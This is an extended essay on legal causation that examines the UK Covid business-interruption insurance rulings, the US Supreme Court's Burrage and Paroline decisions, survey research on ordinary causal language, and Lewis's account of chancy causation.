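It took both rough seas and bad design to sink the yacht. In the lockdown case, the judges applied the same analysis to thousands of infections, even though no single infection was necessary for the government's measures. They held that the infections together led to the measures and that each was an equal cause. The insurers argued that any cause must at least meet the but-for test.

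The Supreme Court agreed with the insurers that in the vast majority of cases, in law and in ordinary life, an event does not cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. It thought the main fault of the but-for test is that it counts too many things as causes. If a ship sinks with its cargo, the cargo would not have been lost but for the decision to build the ship or the buyer's decision to buy the goods, yet nobody would call either decision the proximate cause. This is why lawyers usually treat the test as a first requirement and then look for something more.

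The test also sometimes excludes real causes. The judges cited the familiar example of two merging fires, and one of two hunters who shoot a hiker at the same moment. Either fire would have been sufficient alone, and either bullet would have killed the hiker instantly. In another example, adapted from the tort scholar Jane Stapleton, 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. The judges thought it absurd to conclude that nobody's actions destroyed the bus. Stapleton had also described company directors who vote unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough. The judges thought it reasonable to treat every director's vote as a cause.

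The insurers' lawyers also objected that no insurance case had allowed a claim that failed the but-for test. The FCA found some, all about legal costs. In one, from New Zealand, a company director and another person shared lawyers, but the policy covered only the director. The insurer had to pay the shared costs, even though defending the other person would have incurred them anyway. This is a counterexample, but it resembles the two fires more than the bus, because the claim against the director was enough by itself to make the shared work necessary. For contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient, the court relied mainly on the examples.

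### Does context decide what is a cause?

The lockdown had far more contributors than the bus. The Supreme Court asked what happens when there are, say, 200,000 contributors, and quoted Wright's argument that even a teaspoon of water contributes to a flood. It disagreed with him insofar as he meant that causation is purely a question of fact. It held that whether one of very many events counts as a cause depends on the context in which the question arises. Under an insurance policy, fault is irrelevant, and all that matters is which risks the insurer agreed to cover.

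The judges and Wright may disagree less than it appears. In the next paragraph of the judgment, the judges wrote that a causal connection "seems incontrovertible" in examples like the bus, and that whether it is enough to make an insurer pay depends on the parties' agreement. Wright could accept both statements, since he also separates causal contribution from its legal consequences. The judges would disagree with him about causation itself only if they found a context in which a push on the bus was not a cause, and the insurance dispute did not require them to find one.

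The judges' main conclusion, in the same paragraph, was that nothing in the concept of causation prevents an insured event from being a proximate cause of a loss that it brings about in combination with many similar uninsured events, "even if the occurrence of the insured peril is neither necessary nor sufficient". The combination must still make the loss inevitable enough.

The conclusion is only that such an event *can* be a proximate cause. Whether the local infections were proximate causes under these policies was a question of interpretation. Song, in *Revisiting Concurrent Causation and Principles in English Insurance Law*, argues that the idea of several proximate causes remains largely theoretical in English courts even after this ruling, and that lawyers have long read too general a principle into the *Miss Jay Jay* case. Song would rather focus on how causation interacts with the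 interpretation of a policy.

### What the policies meant

The judges asked what the parties to such a policy would reasonably have intended. Everyone knows that infectious diseases can spread quickly and unpredictably. An outbreak serious enough to close a business is unlikely to stay inside a circle drawn around the premises, and the authorities will respond to the whole outbreak. Under a but-for test, the cases outside the circle would cancel the cover for those inside it, giving the insurer much the same protection as an express exclusion of losses to which outside cases contributed. The court thought insurers who wanted such an exclusion should have written one.

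This is a strong argument about the contract, but it does not by itself show that the local cases were causes in any wider sense, because people can agree to pay each other on whatever condition they like. Support for the wider claim has to come from the examples of the bus and the board.

### Weighing local cases against the rest

The insurer QBE offered an alternative in case the court rejected the but-for test. Its lawyer, Michael Crane, proposed comparing all the insured cases together with all the uninsured ones to see whether the two groups had an equal or similar effect. By the time the government acted, Covid-19 had spread across most of the country, so the cases within any one circle were few compared with the rest. On this *weighing approach*, the uninsured cases would have been overwhelmingly the dominant cause, and the insurers would have owed nothing.

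The Supreme Court accepted that the policies' wording was compatible with this approach but found that the approach made no commercial sense. Weighing might be appropriate if each group of cases had caused a separate part of the loss. But the lockdown affected each business as a whole, and nobody could say which part of a restaurant's lost income came from which infections, so any group of cases had to count as a cause of all the loss or none of it.

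The approach would also have been hard to apply. If a local outbreak straddled the edge of a circle, someone would have to find out where every infected person had been and then decide what share of the cases had to fall inside. Causes need not be exactly equal to be proximate, so half could not be the minimum, but the policies gave no reason to choose 40 percent, 30 percent or any other figure. They also did not specify whether a small share might be enough if the number of cases was large.

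The judges' deeper objection was that cover would depend on events outside the circle. If at least half of the cases had to be inside it, the insurer would pay nothing with 100 cases inside and 120 outside, but would pay in full with 100 inside and 80 outside, even if the authorities would have imposed the same restrictions either way. The judges called it "whimsical" that a policyholder would lose cover because more people elsewhere were ill.

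A 25-mile limit is arbitrary too, as they acknowledged, and so is a 30-mile-per-hour speed limit, but both are clear and easy to apply. The weighing approach would have added a new arbitrary element without providing a clear rule.

The court therefore treated each case as a separate and equally effective cause of the government's measures. A policyholder had to prove only that the government was responding to cases that included at least one inside the radius. The insurers objected that a business on the Isles of Scilly could then claim because a trawler with one infected person on board had passed within 25 miles. The judges answered that the policies were not meant to include someone who merely passed through and met nobody who lived there. Under the court's rule, though, one infected resident of an island would still entitle every insured business within 25 miles to claim for the effects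 of a national lockdown. As with Harriet's 1 percent push on the car, the size of a contribution doesn't affect whether it was a cause.

### Stapleton's test on the bus

The judges borrowed Stapleton's examples but did not adopt her test. Her 2013 article *Unnecessary Causes* considers contributions that were unnecessary because part of the mechanism behind an injury was "over-subscribed", meaning that there was more of it than the injury required. Her *extended but-for test* counts an event as a cause if it actually contributed to an element of what the outcome required. Destroying the bus required a certain force. Without any one person's push, the bus would still have gone over, but with less force. Each push therefore contributed to the required force, so the test counts all 20 people as causes.

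Wright's NESS test gives the same answer. If 13 people were enough, there are 77,520 minimal sufficient sets, and each person belongs to 50,388 of them. If 14 were needed, there are 38,760 sets, and each person belongs to 27,132. Every person passes the test whichever number is right.

The two tests differ more when contributions are unequal or arrive late. To count a very weak push as a cause, Wright has to build a sufficient set that includes only part of somebody else's push. Stapleton only has to observe that the weak push added to the force. Her test also excludes the stone that flew through an empty window frame, since it contributed nothing to breaking the glass. The NESS test needed a more careful definition of sufficiency to exclude it.

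But Stapleton's test gets these answers easily because it assumes we already know what counts as an actual contribution. That assumption is harmless when the contributions are pushes, since we know from physics how they combine. It is more of a problem when the contributions are infections and the outcome is a decision by ministers, who responded to what they knew or believed about the illnesses rather than to the illnesses themselves.

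### If causes must be necessary

James Edelman, an Australian judge, argues in *Unnecessary Causation* (2014) that every cause must pass the but-for test, and he repeats the thesis in *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility* (2015). Both talks predate the lockdown case. Edelman therefore holds, or is at least committed to holding, that none of the 20 people caused the destruction of the bus.

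Edelman allows that unnecessary contributors may sometimes be liable. Courts can replace causation with some other link between a person's conduct and a loss, or require no link at all, but they should say that they are doing so. If judges stretch the word "cause" or appeal to common sense, they hide their reasons for holding someone liable. In Edelman's view, causation is a question of metaphysics, so it cannot vary from one area of law to another. This contradicts the Supreme Court's claim that context decides whether one of many events counts as a cause.

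The demand for openness is reasonable, and meeting it would not necessarily change the result for policyholders. A court could say that the local infections *contributed* to the lockdown without causing it, and that a contribution was enough for the policies to apply. This reading is natural for a policy that covers losses "following" a disease, but less so for one that covers losses "as a result of" a disease, a phrase that seems to require causation. The Supreme Court applied the same rule to both wordings.

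Defenders of Edelman's thesis also have to explain what did destroy the bus. They can say that the 20 people together were necessary, as collectivists say about the two vandals and the window. They can give the same answer for the lockdown, which would not have happened if there had been no cases of Covid-19. But that answer would not help a pub whose policy covered only the cases nearby.

Edelman allows that the answer can depend on how we describe the outcome. If someone takes heroin after already overdosing on prescription drugs, the heroin did not cause the overdose, but it did cause an overdose *that included heroin*. Similarly, the cases around a pub were necessary for a lockdown that responded to those cases among others. But they pass the necessity test easily only because the description of the outcome already includes them. The pub's owner wanted compensation for being closed, however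 anyone described the government's reasons.

### How much did the insurers owe?

Dropping the but-for test raises a further problem, because people normally measure a loss by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Edelman describes a driver who carelessly hit a Rolls-Royce on a panel that another driver had already damaged. The owner could not make the second driver pay for repairs, because the panel needed repairing anyway. By the same reasoning, each of the 20 people could say that the owner of the bus would have been no better off if that one person had stayed at home.

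Stapleton separates two questions that the but-for test combines. The first is whether wrongful conduct contributed to an injury, and the second is whether the injury left the victim worse off than he would have been had nobody wronged him. If all 20 people acted wrongfully, the second question compares what happened with a case in which none of them pushed and the owner still has a bus. If a landslide had supplied enough force to destroy the bus and one careless person also pushed, that person would have contributed to the injury but would not have left the owner worse off.

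Most of the insurance policies contained *trends clauses*, which calculate a loss by comparing a business's income with that of an earlier period, adjusted to show what the business would have earned if the insured event had not occurred. If we imagine that only the local infections had not occurred, the lockdown still happens and the calculated loss is zero. The court would then have ruled that the policies covered these businesses, but the businesses would have received nothing.

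To avoid this, the Supreme Court held that the adjustments should leave out everything with the same underlying cause as the insured event. The business's results are therefore compared with what they would have been without the pandemic. Suppose the government orders a restaurant to close and its income falls to zero. Many customers would have stayed at home anyway because of other restrictions, but the insurer cannot reduce the payment for that reason. But if the restaurant's star chef was already due to leave for unrelated reasons, the insurer can reduce the payment to reflect the customers who would have left with the chef. The rule can also work against a policyholder. For example, a shop cannot claim the extra profits it would have made as the only one in town allowed to open.

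Insurers had sometimes calculated losses in this way before. After floods in the English town of Cockermouth in 2009, they paid shopkeepers as if each shop had been the only one to flood, although a dry shop on a ruined street would have had few customers. But a 2010 ruling denied the owners of a New Orleans hotel compensation for losses they would have suffered anyway from hurricane damage to the rest of the city. Leggatt and Hamblen now overruled that decision, although according to the court's summary, Leggatt had been one of the arbitrators in the dispute and Hamblen the judge who heard the appeal.

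The court therefore still used the but-for comparison, but imagined away the whole pandemic. The judges justified this by the purpose of the insurance, since the parties would expect a disease that closes a business to harm its trade in other ways at the same time. That reason is specific to the contract, so we cannot use it to decide what to imagine away when a court has to value one push on a bus.

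### Disease at the premises

Some policies covered disease only at the business's own premises. The claimants in the Court of Appeal's *London International Exhibition Centre PLC v Allianz Insurance PLC* (2024) included a large London exhibition center, a hairdresser, two gyms and several restaurants. The judges assumed for the purposes of the case that at least one infected person had been on site at each business before it closed.

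The insurers argued that these policies required a tighter causal link. Some said the infection at the premises had to be necessary or sufficient for the closure. Others said it had to be a "distinct effective cause", meaning that the authorities had to be responding to the presence of the disease at those premises. In practice, all these tests required the authorities to know, or at least reasonably believe, that somebody there had been infected.

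The trial judge had tested such arguments with an example of two neighboring restaurants. Mario's policy covers disease at his restaurant, and Costas's covers disease within a mile. If Mario catches Covid-19, his illness counts as a cause of Costas's restaurant closing under the Supreme Court's ruling. On the insurers' view, it would not count as a cause of Mario's own restaurant closing.

The Court of Appeal started from the policies and reached the same result as the trial judge. The policies covered diseases such as cholera, plague and SARS, which seldom stay in one building. The more widely such a disease spreads, the more likely the authorities are to close businesses, and the harder it becomes to show that any one infection was necessary. A but-for test would therefore remove the cover when policyholders most needed it. The judges also rejected any requirement that the authorities knew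 about the infection at the claimant's premises. Suppose all 20 restaurants on a London street have had infections, but the council knows about only ten and urgently closes the whole street. The judges thought it would be surprising and unjust if only those ten could claim.

On March 10, 2020, the UK had 914 reported cases, while the government's scientific advisers thought there might be 5,000 to 10,000. The Court of Appeal held that the government was responding to every case, including those it knew must exist but could not locate. By that reasoning, an unreported infection at a hairdresser's was a cause of the lockdown. Yet without that infection, ministers might have seen the same reports and estimates. A person who pushes the bus adds to the force on it, but it is unclear what such an infection added to the grounds for the decision. A strict reader of either Wright or Stapleton could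 accept the 20 pushes as causes and still ask for evidence that this infection affected the decision, perhaps by spreading to someone whose case the authorities recorded.

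## A fatal drug mixture and a restitution order: two US rulings

In 2014, seven years before the lockdown ruling, the US Supreme Court decided two cases about partial causes. In January, it held that a dealer's heroin did not count as the cause of a customer's death merely because it contributed to a fatal mixture of drugs. In April, it held that a man who possessed illegal images of a child owed her compensation for part of her losses, although thousands of other people had the images and nobody could show that she would have been better off without him. Both decisions interpreted criminal statutes that require a harm to be the "result" of what the defendant did.

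### The heroin in the mixture

*Burrage v. United States* (2014), a US Supreme Court case, concerned the death of Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user. One morning he smoked marijuana and stole some oxycodone pills, which he later injected. He then bought a gram of heroin from Marcus Burrage and injected some immediately and more after midnight. His wife found him dead the next morning.

A toxicologist found several drugs in Banka's body and concluded that the heroin had interacted with the others to stop his breathing. Only morphine, which the body makes from heroin, was above the level that a normal prescription would produce. A state medical examiner gave the cause of death as "mixed drug intoxication", to which heroin, oxycodone and two tranquilizers all contributed. Nobody was prepared to testify that the heroin alone would have killed Banka, and neither expert could say whether he would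 have lived without it, though the examiner thought his death would have been much less likely.

A sale of this size normally carries a sentence of up to 20 years, but if death "results from the use" of the drug, the sentence is at least 20 years and can be life. Burrage's lawyers wanted the judge to tell the jury that the government had to prove Banka would not have died without the heroin. The judge instead told the jury that the government had to prove the heroin was "a contributing cause" of his death. The jury convicted Burrage, who received 20 years, and an appeals court upheld the instruction.

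The government conceded before the Supreme Court that it had no evidence that Banka would have lived without the heroin. It argued that a drug can count as a cause of death without being necessary or sufficient for it, if the drug contributes to a combined force that is itself a but-for cause. Here that force was mixed-drug intoxication, without which Banka would not have died. The government also pointed out that at least 46 percent of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug, so a stricter test could be hard to meet in many cases.

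Banka's death differs from the case of the seven polluters because nobody knew whether the heroin was necessary. The drugs together may have been just enough to kill him, in which case the heroin was a but-for cause, or they may have been more than enough.

Under Wright's NESS test, this uncertainty would not have mattered. Suppose the drugs' effects add up, a total effect of T is fatal, and the heroin supplied h, which is less than T. If the other drugs supplied less than T, the heroin was necessary for the death. If they supplied T or more, the heroin and just enough of the other drugs to supply T − h form a sufficient set, which would not be sufficient without the heroin. Either way, the heroin is a cause as long as it added to the effect, and both experts testified that it did. Burrage's minimum sentence therefore depended on which test the court chose.

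### A home run in the first inning

The court chose the but-for test, and all nine justices agreed to overturn the conviction for causing the death. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the main opinion, gave "results from" its ordinary meaning because the statute does not define the phrase. In his example, the first batter of a baseball game hits a home run and his team wins 1–0. Anyone who knows English and baseball would agree that the victory resulted from the home run, even though it also resulted from good pitching. But if the team wins 5–2, a reader would be surprised if a newspaper reported that the victory resulted from that early home run.

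The 5–2 game is a threshold case. The team scored five runs and needed three to beat its opponent's two, so no single run was necessary or sufficient. Scalia is probably right about the newspaper, but his explanation applies equally to the other four runs. If the victory resulted only from things that were necessary for it, it did not result from any of the runs. Yet nobody would be surprised to read that the team won because of its hitting. The sentence about the first home run may sound odd because it singles out one of five similar runs for no apparent reason, like naming one of the 20 people who pushed the bus. That oddness does not show that the run played no part in causing the victory.

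Scalia also relied on earlier cases, in which the court had read "because of" in employment laws as requiring a but-for cause and had treated "based on" and "by reason of" similarly. He concluded that Congress uses such phrases with this traditional meaning unless the text or context indicates otherwise. If Congress had wanted a looser test, it could have written "contributes to". Five states had passed special causation rules for concurrent causes. An established tort law textbook had proposed a rule that was in effect the government's, but as of 1984, two years before Congress passed the drug provision, its authors knew of no judge who had approved it.

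Sperino (2023) disputes this history in *The Causation Canon*, arguing that the practice of reading any causal word in a statute as a but-for requirement did not exist until 2013 and was not certain until 2020. Sperino says a quick look at the court's cases from the previous forty years disproves the claim that the practice is ancient.

Johnson (2016), in *Cause-in-Fact After Burrage v. United States*, makes a similar objection about state law. Scalia wrote that state courts usually read similar criminal statutes as requiring but-for causation. Johnson considers this mistaken and cites many state decisions that held people responsible for a death if they contributed to it, or hastened it even by a moment. Only one of the three state cases Scalia cited was about a death. The others concerned a racially motivated crime and the exclusion of illegally obtained evidence. The case about a death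 came from Michigan, which Scalia elsewhere listed among the states whose courts had accepted a "substantial factor" or "contributing factor" test.

Johnson also questions Scalia's use of the Model Penal Code, an influential set of proposed criminal laws from the American Law Institute. The code defines a cause by the but-for test, and its drafters rejected an amendment that would have added substantial factors. But Herbert Wechsler, who led the drafting, argued that the amendment was unnecessary. If two people each shoot a man fatally, he proposed describing the result as "death from two bullet wounds", for which both shots were necessary. Banka's death, if similarly described as death from a mixture that included heroin, would not have happened without the heroin.

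Wechsler's proposal is evidence that the code was not meant to exclude such cases, but it is less useful as a test of causation. We can describe a death as being *from* two wounds only if we have already decided that both contributed to it, so applying the but-for test to that description only restates the decision.

### How small a contribution?

Scalia's other main reason was the need for clear criminal laws. Taken literally, the government's test would make every positive contribution a cause, "however small". At the hearing, the government's lawyer said the test excluded causes that were too insubstantial, but the lawyer could not say how substantial a cause had to be. Scalia asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50 percent more likely, or 15 percent, or five. He doubted that a jury could answer such a question beyond a reasonable doubt.

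This is a better argument than the baseball game. In a civil case, a judge who counts a trivial contribution as a cause can still excuse the person who made it or order a smaller payment. Under the drug statute, a finding that the death resulted from the heroin carries a mandatory minimum of 20 years. Counting every contribution as a cause would be clear but very harsh, and an exception for small contributions would reduce the harshness at the expense of clarity. The but-for test avoids this dilemma, although juries must still decide what would have happened without the drug. Scalia found cases in which experts had testified that one of several drugs was a but-for cause, so the requirement could be met. If it isn't met, the dealer is still guilty of selling the drug.

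Scalia added that such policy arguments were irrelevant because the court had to apply the statute as Congress wrote it. He also invoked the *rule of lenity*, under which a court resolves doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result only because of the rule of lenity. She did not accept that the same causal words must have the same scope in every law.

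Courts generally hold two attackers responsible if one stabs a man fatally just as the other shoots him in the head, though neither attack was necessary for his death. Scalia declined to accept or reject this exception, since there was no evidence that the heroin was sufficient alone. The holding therefore applies "at least" where the drug was not independently sufficient. If a later court accepts the exception, two dealers whose drugs were each enough to kill a customer could both receive the longer sentence. But if three dealers each sold a drug, and any two of the drugs were enough to kill but no single one was, none of the dealers could receive it, because no drug was necessary or sufficient alone. It is hard to see why adding a third dealer and reducing each dose should mean that nobody caused the death.

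### Thousands of possessors

Three months later, the US Supreme Court decided *Paroline v. United States* (2014). The case concerned a woman known in court as Amy, whose uncle had abused her as a child and made images of the abuse. She seemed to be recovering until, at 17, she learned that people were trading the images online. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing illegal images, including two of her. Amy asked for almost $3.4 million from him, mostly for lost income and the rest for treatment.

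Federal law requires anyone convicted of this crime to pay "the full amount of the victim's losses", which the Supreme Court read as only the losses that the offender's own offense proximately caused. The trial judge awarded nothing, because the government had not proved what losses, if any, Paroline had caused. The appeals court held him liable for all of Amy's losses from the trade in her images.

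Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the main opinion, explained that Amy would recover nothing under the but-for test. Paroline was one of thousands of anonymous possessors. Amy's distress would probably have been less if ten people had seen the images instead of thousands, but nobody could prove that one fewer viewer would have reduced it. She did not know who Paroline was, and both sides agreed that none of her losses came from knowing about him specifically. The exception for independently sufficient causes did not help her either, because his possession of two images could not have caused all her losses by itself.

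Amy and the government turned to theories of *aggregate causation*, which treat each person as a cause if their combined conduct was a but-for cause and applying the test to them one at a time would excuse them all. They also cited the Restatement's causal sets. Kennedy described the example of the three people who lean on a car and gave his own view of such rules:

"These alternative causal tests are a kind of legal fiction or construct."

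Kennedy wrote that if conduct is neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome, then strictly speaking it did not cause the outcome. On this view, Able, Baker and Charlie caused the car's fall only in a legal fiction. Kennedy still considered the principles behind the fiction sound, because it would be absurd to deny a remedy to someone wronged by many people but grant one to someone wronged by a single person.

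Kennedy gave no argument for the claim about strict causation, and the UK judges later took the opposite view, that nothing in the concept of causation excludes such a contributor. Kennedy's approach is closer to that of Edelman, who thinks courts may hold unnecessary contributors liable but should admit that they are departing from causation, which Kennedy did admit.

Amy's distress came from knowing that a large and unknown number of people had seen the images, and she would have known this without Paroline. A push on a car adds force whether or not anyone notices it, but the effect of Paroline's offense is harder to identify. Like an infection that ministers never heard about in the lockdown case, it was one of the facts to which she was responding, but it is unclear what it added to her response. Sotomayor gave the partial answer that people who download such images sustain the market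 that keeps them in circulation.

### Why not the whole loss?

Amy argued that each possessor belonged to a set of people whose conduct was sufficient for her losses. She concluded that each was a cause of all the losses and owed the full amount. This follows if we apply the theory of causal sets as stated, because it treats each member of a set as a cause of the whole outcome, not of a fraction of it.

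Kennedy refused to take the fiction that far. Paroline had had no contact with most of the others, so the case was unlike a group attack on one victim. He would have had to pay for what perhaps tens of thousands of people had done, with no clear legal way to recover any of the money from them. Kennedy thought such an order might even violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines, since restitution is partly a punishment. Paroline's part was also very small compared with that of the uncle who made the images or the people who distributed them.

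But an award of nothing would have defeated the purpose of a mandatory law and suggested to offenders that possessing widely traded images harms nobody. The court therefore told trial judges to order an amount that fits the defendant's "relative role in the causal process" behind the victim's losses. For someone like Paroline, the amount should be neither severe nor token. Kennedy deliberately gave no formula, but judges could consider how many offenders had been convicted or probably would be, how many others there probably were, how many images the defendant had, and whether he had distributed them or helped to make them.

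Amy objected that her losses were indivisible. She argued that if it is a fiction that Paroline caused $1,000 or $10,000 of them, the court might as well accept the fiction that he caused them all. Kennedy called this a non sequitur, since a court that needs a fiction can choose the one that best serves the statute's purposes. He gives a fair account of what courts may do, but he concedes that the award does not measure an amount of loss that Paroline actually caused.

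### Two dissents and a new statute

Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Scalia and Justice Clarence Thomas, would have awarded Amy nothing. He was willing to assume that Paroline had contributed something to her losses, but he thought the law also required the government to prove the *amount* that resulted from his offense, and nobody had suggested how to find it. Earlier courts had ordered similar offenders to pay Amy anything from $50 to $530,000. Roberts thought Kennedy's factors would not help, because the only relevant comparison was with everyone who had contributed, including those the police would never catch. Amy's own lawyers had put Paroline's share on that basis at 1/71,000, or $47. Roberts considered any larger figure arbitrary and wanted Congress to fix the statute.

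Sotomayor, dissenting alone, would have awarded the full amount. She accepted aggregate causation and argued that the words "full amount" did not allow courts to award only a share of the losses. Under ordinary tort law, people who intentionally contribute to an indivisible injury are each liable for all of it. Courts could protect individual defendants by spreading the payments over time. Amy's expert had estimated her losses over 60 years, so a wealthy offender could pay about $56,000 a year, and payments from others would reduce what he owed. Sotomayor objected that Roberts's reading would deny Amy restitution because too many people had wronged her.

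Both dissents give a simpler answer than Kennedy does to how much Paroline owes under the statute. One concludes that he owes nothing because he caused no loss that anyone could identify, and the other that he owes everything because he was a cause of all the losses. Kennedy's share fits the text less easily, but it avoids both making the law useless and imposing an enormous debt on one minor offender.

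In the Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act of 2018, Congress wrote Kennedy's standard of the defendant's relative causal role into the restitution law. It also added a minimum of $3,000 for each defendant, which Sotomayor had suggested as one possible solution. A victim cannot recover more than his or her total losses, and may instead choose a single payment of $35,000, adjusted for inflation, from a public fund. The minimum prevents awards of $47, but the payment need not match a defendant's proportional share. To recover her $3.4 million in losses, Amy would need more than 1,100 convicted defendants to pay the minimum.

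### Can both rulings be right?

At least four justices apparently thought so. Kennedy, Stephen Breyer, Samuel Alito and Elena Kagan had all joined Scalia's opinion about the heroin, although Alito did not join its discussion of policy. Kennedy then wrote the opinion in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), and Willamette Law Online's summary lists the other three, along with Ginsburg, as joining it.

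Scalia and Kennedy agreed about what causation strictly is. Scalia thought that an outcome does not "result from" something that played a nonessential part in it, and Kennedy called the alternative tests a fiction. Johnson therefore reads the restitution ruling as leaving Scalia's account of ordinary meaning intact. Scalia had also allowed for exceptions where the text or context of a statute points to a looser test. Kennedy found such a context in a law that made restitution mandatory for a crime whose victims could seldom pass the but-for test. The drug law is different because prosecutors can sometimes prove but-for causation, and the law still has a use in cases where they cannot.

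The different stakes also help to reconcile the results. A judge can reduce a payment, but not a minimum prison term, to reflect a small contribution. If the drug statute had set sentences in proportion to a dealer's causal role, the government's proposal would have been much less alarming. Still, the restitution order was also part of a criminal sentence, so the fact that Burrage's case was criminal does not explain why only he received the benefit of the doubt.

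The opinions are harder to reconcile on language and legal history. Scalia concluded that "results from" requires but-for causation. Kennedy wrote that causal language without further explanation "by no means requires but-for causation by its terms". Scalia treated the but-for test as the traditional background and noted that by 1984 no judge had approved the textbook's broader rule. Kennedy cited the same rule and considered alternative standards as much a part of the tradition as the but-for test. The two outcomes are compatible if the but-for test is a default that courts may drop for good reason, but the words alone cannot justify both.

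### Asking the public

Scalia's claim about ordinary meaning is partly about how people talk, so researchers can test it. Macleod (2019) did so in *Ordinary Causation*, using a nationally representative survey of nearly 1,500 jury-eligible people. The survey covered causal language in the Controlled Substances Act (the law in Burrage's case), employment and hate-crime laws, and jury instructions.

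A 2019 review by Marcia McCormick on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend recent scholarship, describes the method. Each participant read a short story based on one of the cases in which the court had required a but-for cause. In one of them, an employer fires an employee whose age is one of two possible reasons, and participants had to decide whether the firing was "because of" age. Macleod wrote four versions of every story and assigned participants to them at random:

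| Version | Would the outcome have happened without the factor? | Was the factor enough without the other one? |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | No | Yes |
| Necessary but insufficient | No | No |
| Unnecessary but sufficient | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | Yes | No |

If the court was right about ordinary usage, participants should have said yes to the first two versions and no to the others. Instead, a sizable majority, 60 percent according to Wright, found causation even when the factor was neither necessary nor sufficient. Whether the factor was sufficient affected the answers much more than whether it was necessary. According to McCormick's review, most participants seemed to understand the statutory words as requiring a substantial factor, the standard Scalia had rejected as too vague.

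The last version of the firing story has only two reasons, so if the employer would have fired the employee without considering age, the other reason must have been enough by itself. Age was then like the smaller polluter whose larger neighbor had already dumped enough to kill the fish. This is a harder case than Able's push because the other contributor needed no help. If people say "because of" even here, they would presumably also say it when all the contributors needed help.

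Macleod concludes that the court was wrong about ordinary usage. The method has a clear advantage over the court's, because a judge who invents an example can choose one that supports an existing view. For instance, the baseball example suggests that unnecessary contributions do not count as causes, but the bus example suggests that they do. McCormick adds that participants in the minority were just as sure as those in the majority that theirs was the only correct reading, so a judge's confidence about ordinary usage is weak evidence of how people actually speak.

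### What a survey can settle

Macleod's participants may have been reporting whom they wanted to hold responsible instead of what the words mean. *Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (2022), a later test of how people apply statutes to simple cases, found the two difficult to separate, though people's answers were more distinct from their own preferences when they were asked how an ordinary reader would understand the text. Macleod's results may have the same problem, because participants' moral preferences, like their causal judgments, followed sufficiency more than necessity. But small changes in the causal wording also changed their answers, even in stories about highly blameworthy conduct, and blame alone would not explain those changes.

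Another difficulty is that Congress passed the drug provision in 1986, but a survey can directly test only how people speak today. *Surveys and Experiments in Statutory Interpretation* (2025) describes a growing body of research that uses surveys to test judges' claims about what a law's words meant to the public when it passed. The time gap probably matters less for "because of" and "results from" than for words whose meaning has visibly changed.

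A survey also cannot show that Congress meant to use words in their everyday sense. Courts often look to everyday meaning in criminal law, and Güver and Kneer (2023), in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*, note that English courts do this explicitly with the word "intention". But Scalia also relied on a legal tradition that supposedly gave causal phrases a settled meaning. A lawyer could accept all of Macleod's survey results and still defend the ruling on that ground. Answering that defense requires historical work such as Sperino's and Johnson's.

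Even if everyday meaning governs, a 60 percent majority is a poor basis for a 20-year minimum sentence. If Wright's figure is right, about two in five people did not find causation when a factor was neither necessary nor sufficient. We would expect such a split if causal language is ambiguous in both ordinary speech and law, as Wright and Puppe (2016) say it is. The survey would then undermine Scalia's claim that the words plainly require a but-for cause, but support Ginsburg's narrower reason for the same result. The rule of lenity favors the defendant where reasonable speakers disagree about whether a death "results from" a drug.

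## A radiation dose and a cancer: contributions to chancy outcomes

Nobody could say whether Joshua Banka would have lived without the heroin. The same doubt arises about most workers who develop cancer after exposure to radiation, because people who were never exposed also get cancer. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 unexposed people develop a certain cancer within 20 years, and that after a given dose of radiation 150 of every 100,000 do. Suppose also that one of those 150 worked at a nuclear weapons plant. The dose was not sufficient for her cancer, since 99,850 people received the same dose and did not develop it. The dose may not have been necessary, since 100 people developed the cancer without it.

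The worker's case differs from the case of the three people leaning on the car. We know that the car would have rolled without Able, because Baker and Charlie were also pushing. We know only that the dose raised the worker's chance of cancer from 0.1 to 0.15 percent. If cancer is partly a matter of pure chance, there may be no fact about whether she would have developed it without the dose.

### Causes that raise the chance

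David Lewis originally analyzed causation in terms of events that would not have occurred without their causes. His 1986 postscripts to *Causation* extend the analysis to events that happen by chance. An event e depends causally on an event c if both occur and, without c, the chance of e would have been far lower than it actually was just after c. For example, someone connects a bomb to a randomizer that counts clicks near a radioactive source. If the bomb goes off, connecting it was a cause of the explosion, however low a chance the randomizer was set to give, because the chance would have been far lower still if nobody had connected it.

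"Much less" here means less by a large factor, so a drop from 1 percent to 0.1 percent counts as much as a drop from 100 percent to 10 percent. Lewis sets no minimum, but each of his examples involves a factor of ten, and the dose multiplied the worker's chance of cancer by only 1.5. So it is doubtful that her cancer depended on the dose in this sense.

The dose could still be a cause through a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before. If the radiation damaged a cell and the cancer grew from that cell, the damage would have been far less likely without the dose, and the cancer far less likely without the damage. Through such a chain, a cause can even lower the chance of its effect. Lewis imagines throwing a switch that turns off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one, which happens to work. Throwing the switch makes the result less likely but still causes it.

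Lewis holds that when chance is genuine, a large enough rise in the chance of e "implies outright" that c was a cause. Some philosophers object that the rise makes causation only probable. If e had an 88 percent chance with c and would have had a 3 percent chance without it, e might still have happened without c, in which case c was not a cause. Lewis replies that this objection assumes a hidden fact about what would have happened. If the laws of nature and all of past history leave e to chance, nothing else could determine whether e would have happened without c. The objection is sound only for "counterfeit" chance, where tiny details we don't know determine the outcome in advance.

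This conclusion is too strong. Suppose Ben connects a bomb in an empty warehouse to a randomizer that gives it a 1 percent chance of exploding at noon. Ann then connects a separate bomb with a 50 percent chance. At noon Ben's bomb destroys the warehouse, and investigators find that Ann's never went off. Just after Ann acted, the warehouse had a 50.5 percent chance of being destroyed, about 50 times what it would have been without her. On Lewis's account, she was a cause of the destruction. Yet her bomb did no more than the stone that flew through the empty window frame. Evidence about which bomb exploded is enough to show this, without appeal to a mysterious hidden fact.

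A defender of Lewis could answer that the warehouse's destruction by Ben's bomb is a different event from its destruction by Ann's, and that Ann did not make destruction by Ben's bomb more likely. But if we distinguish outcomes that finely, we also have to count things like Schaffer's baying hound, which slightly changed how a murder happened, as causes of the murder.

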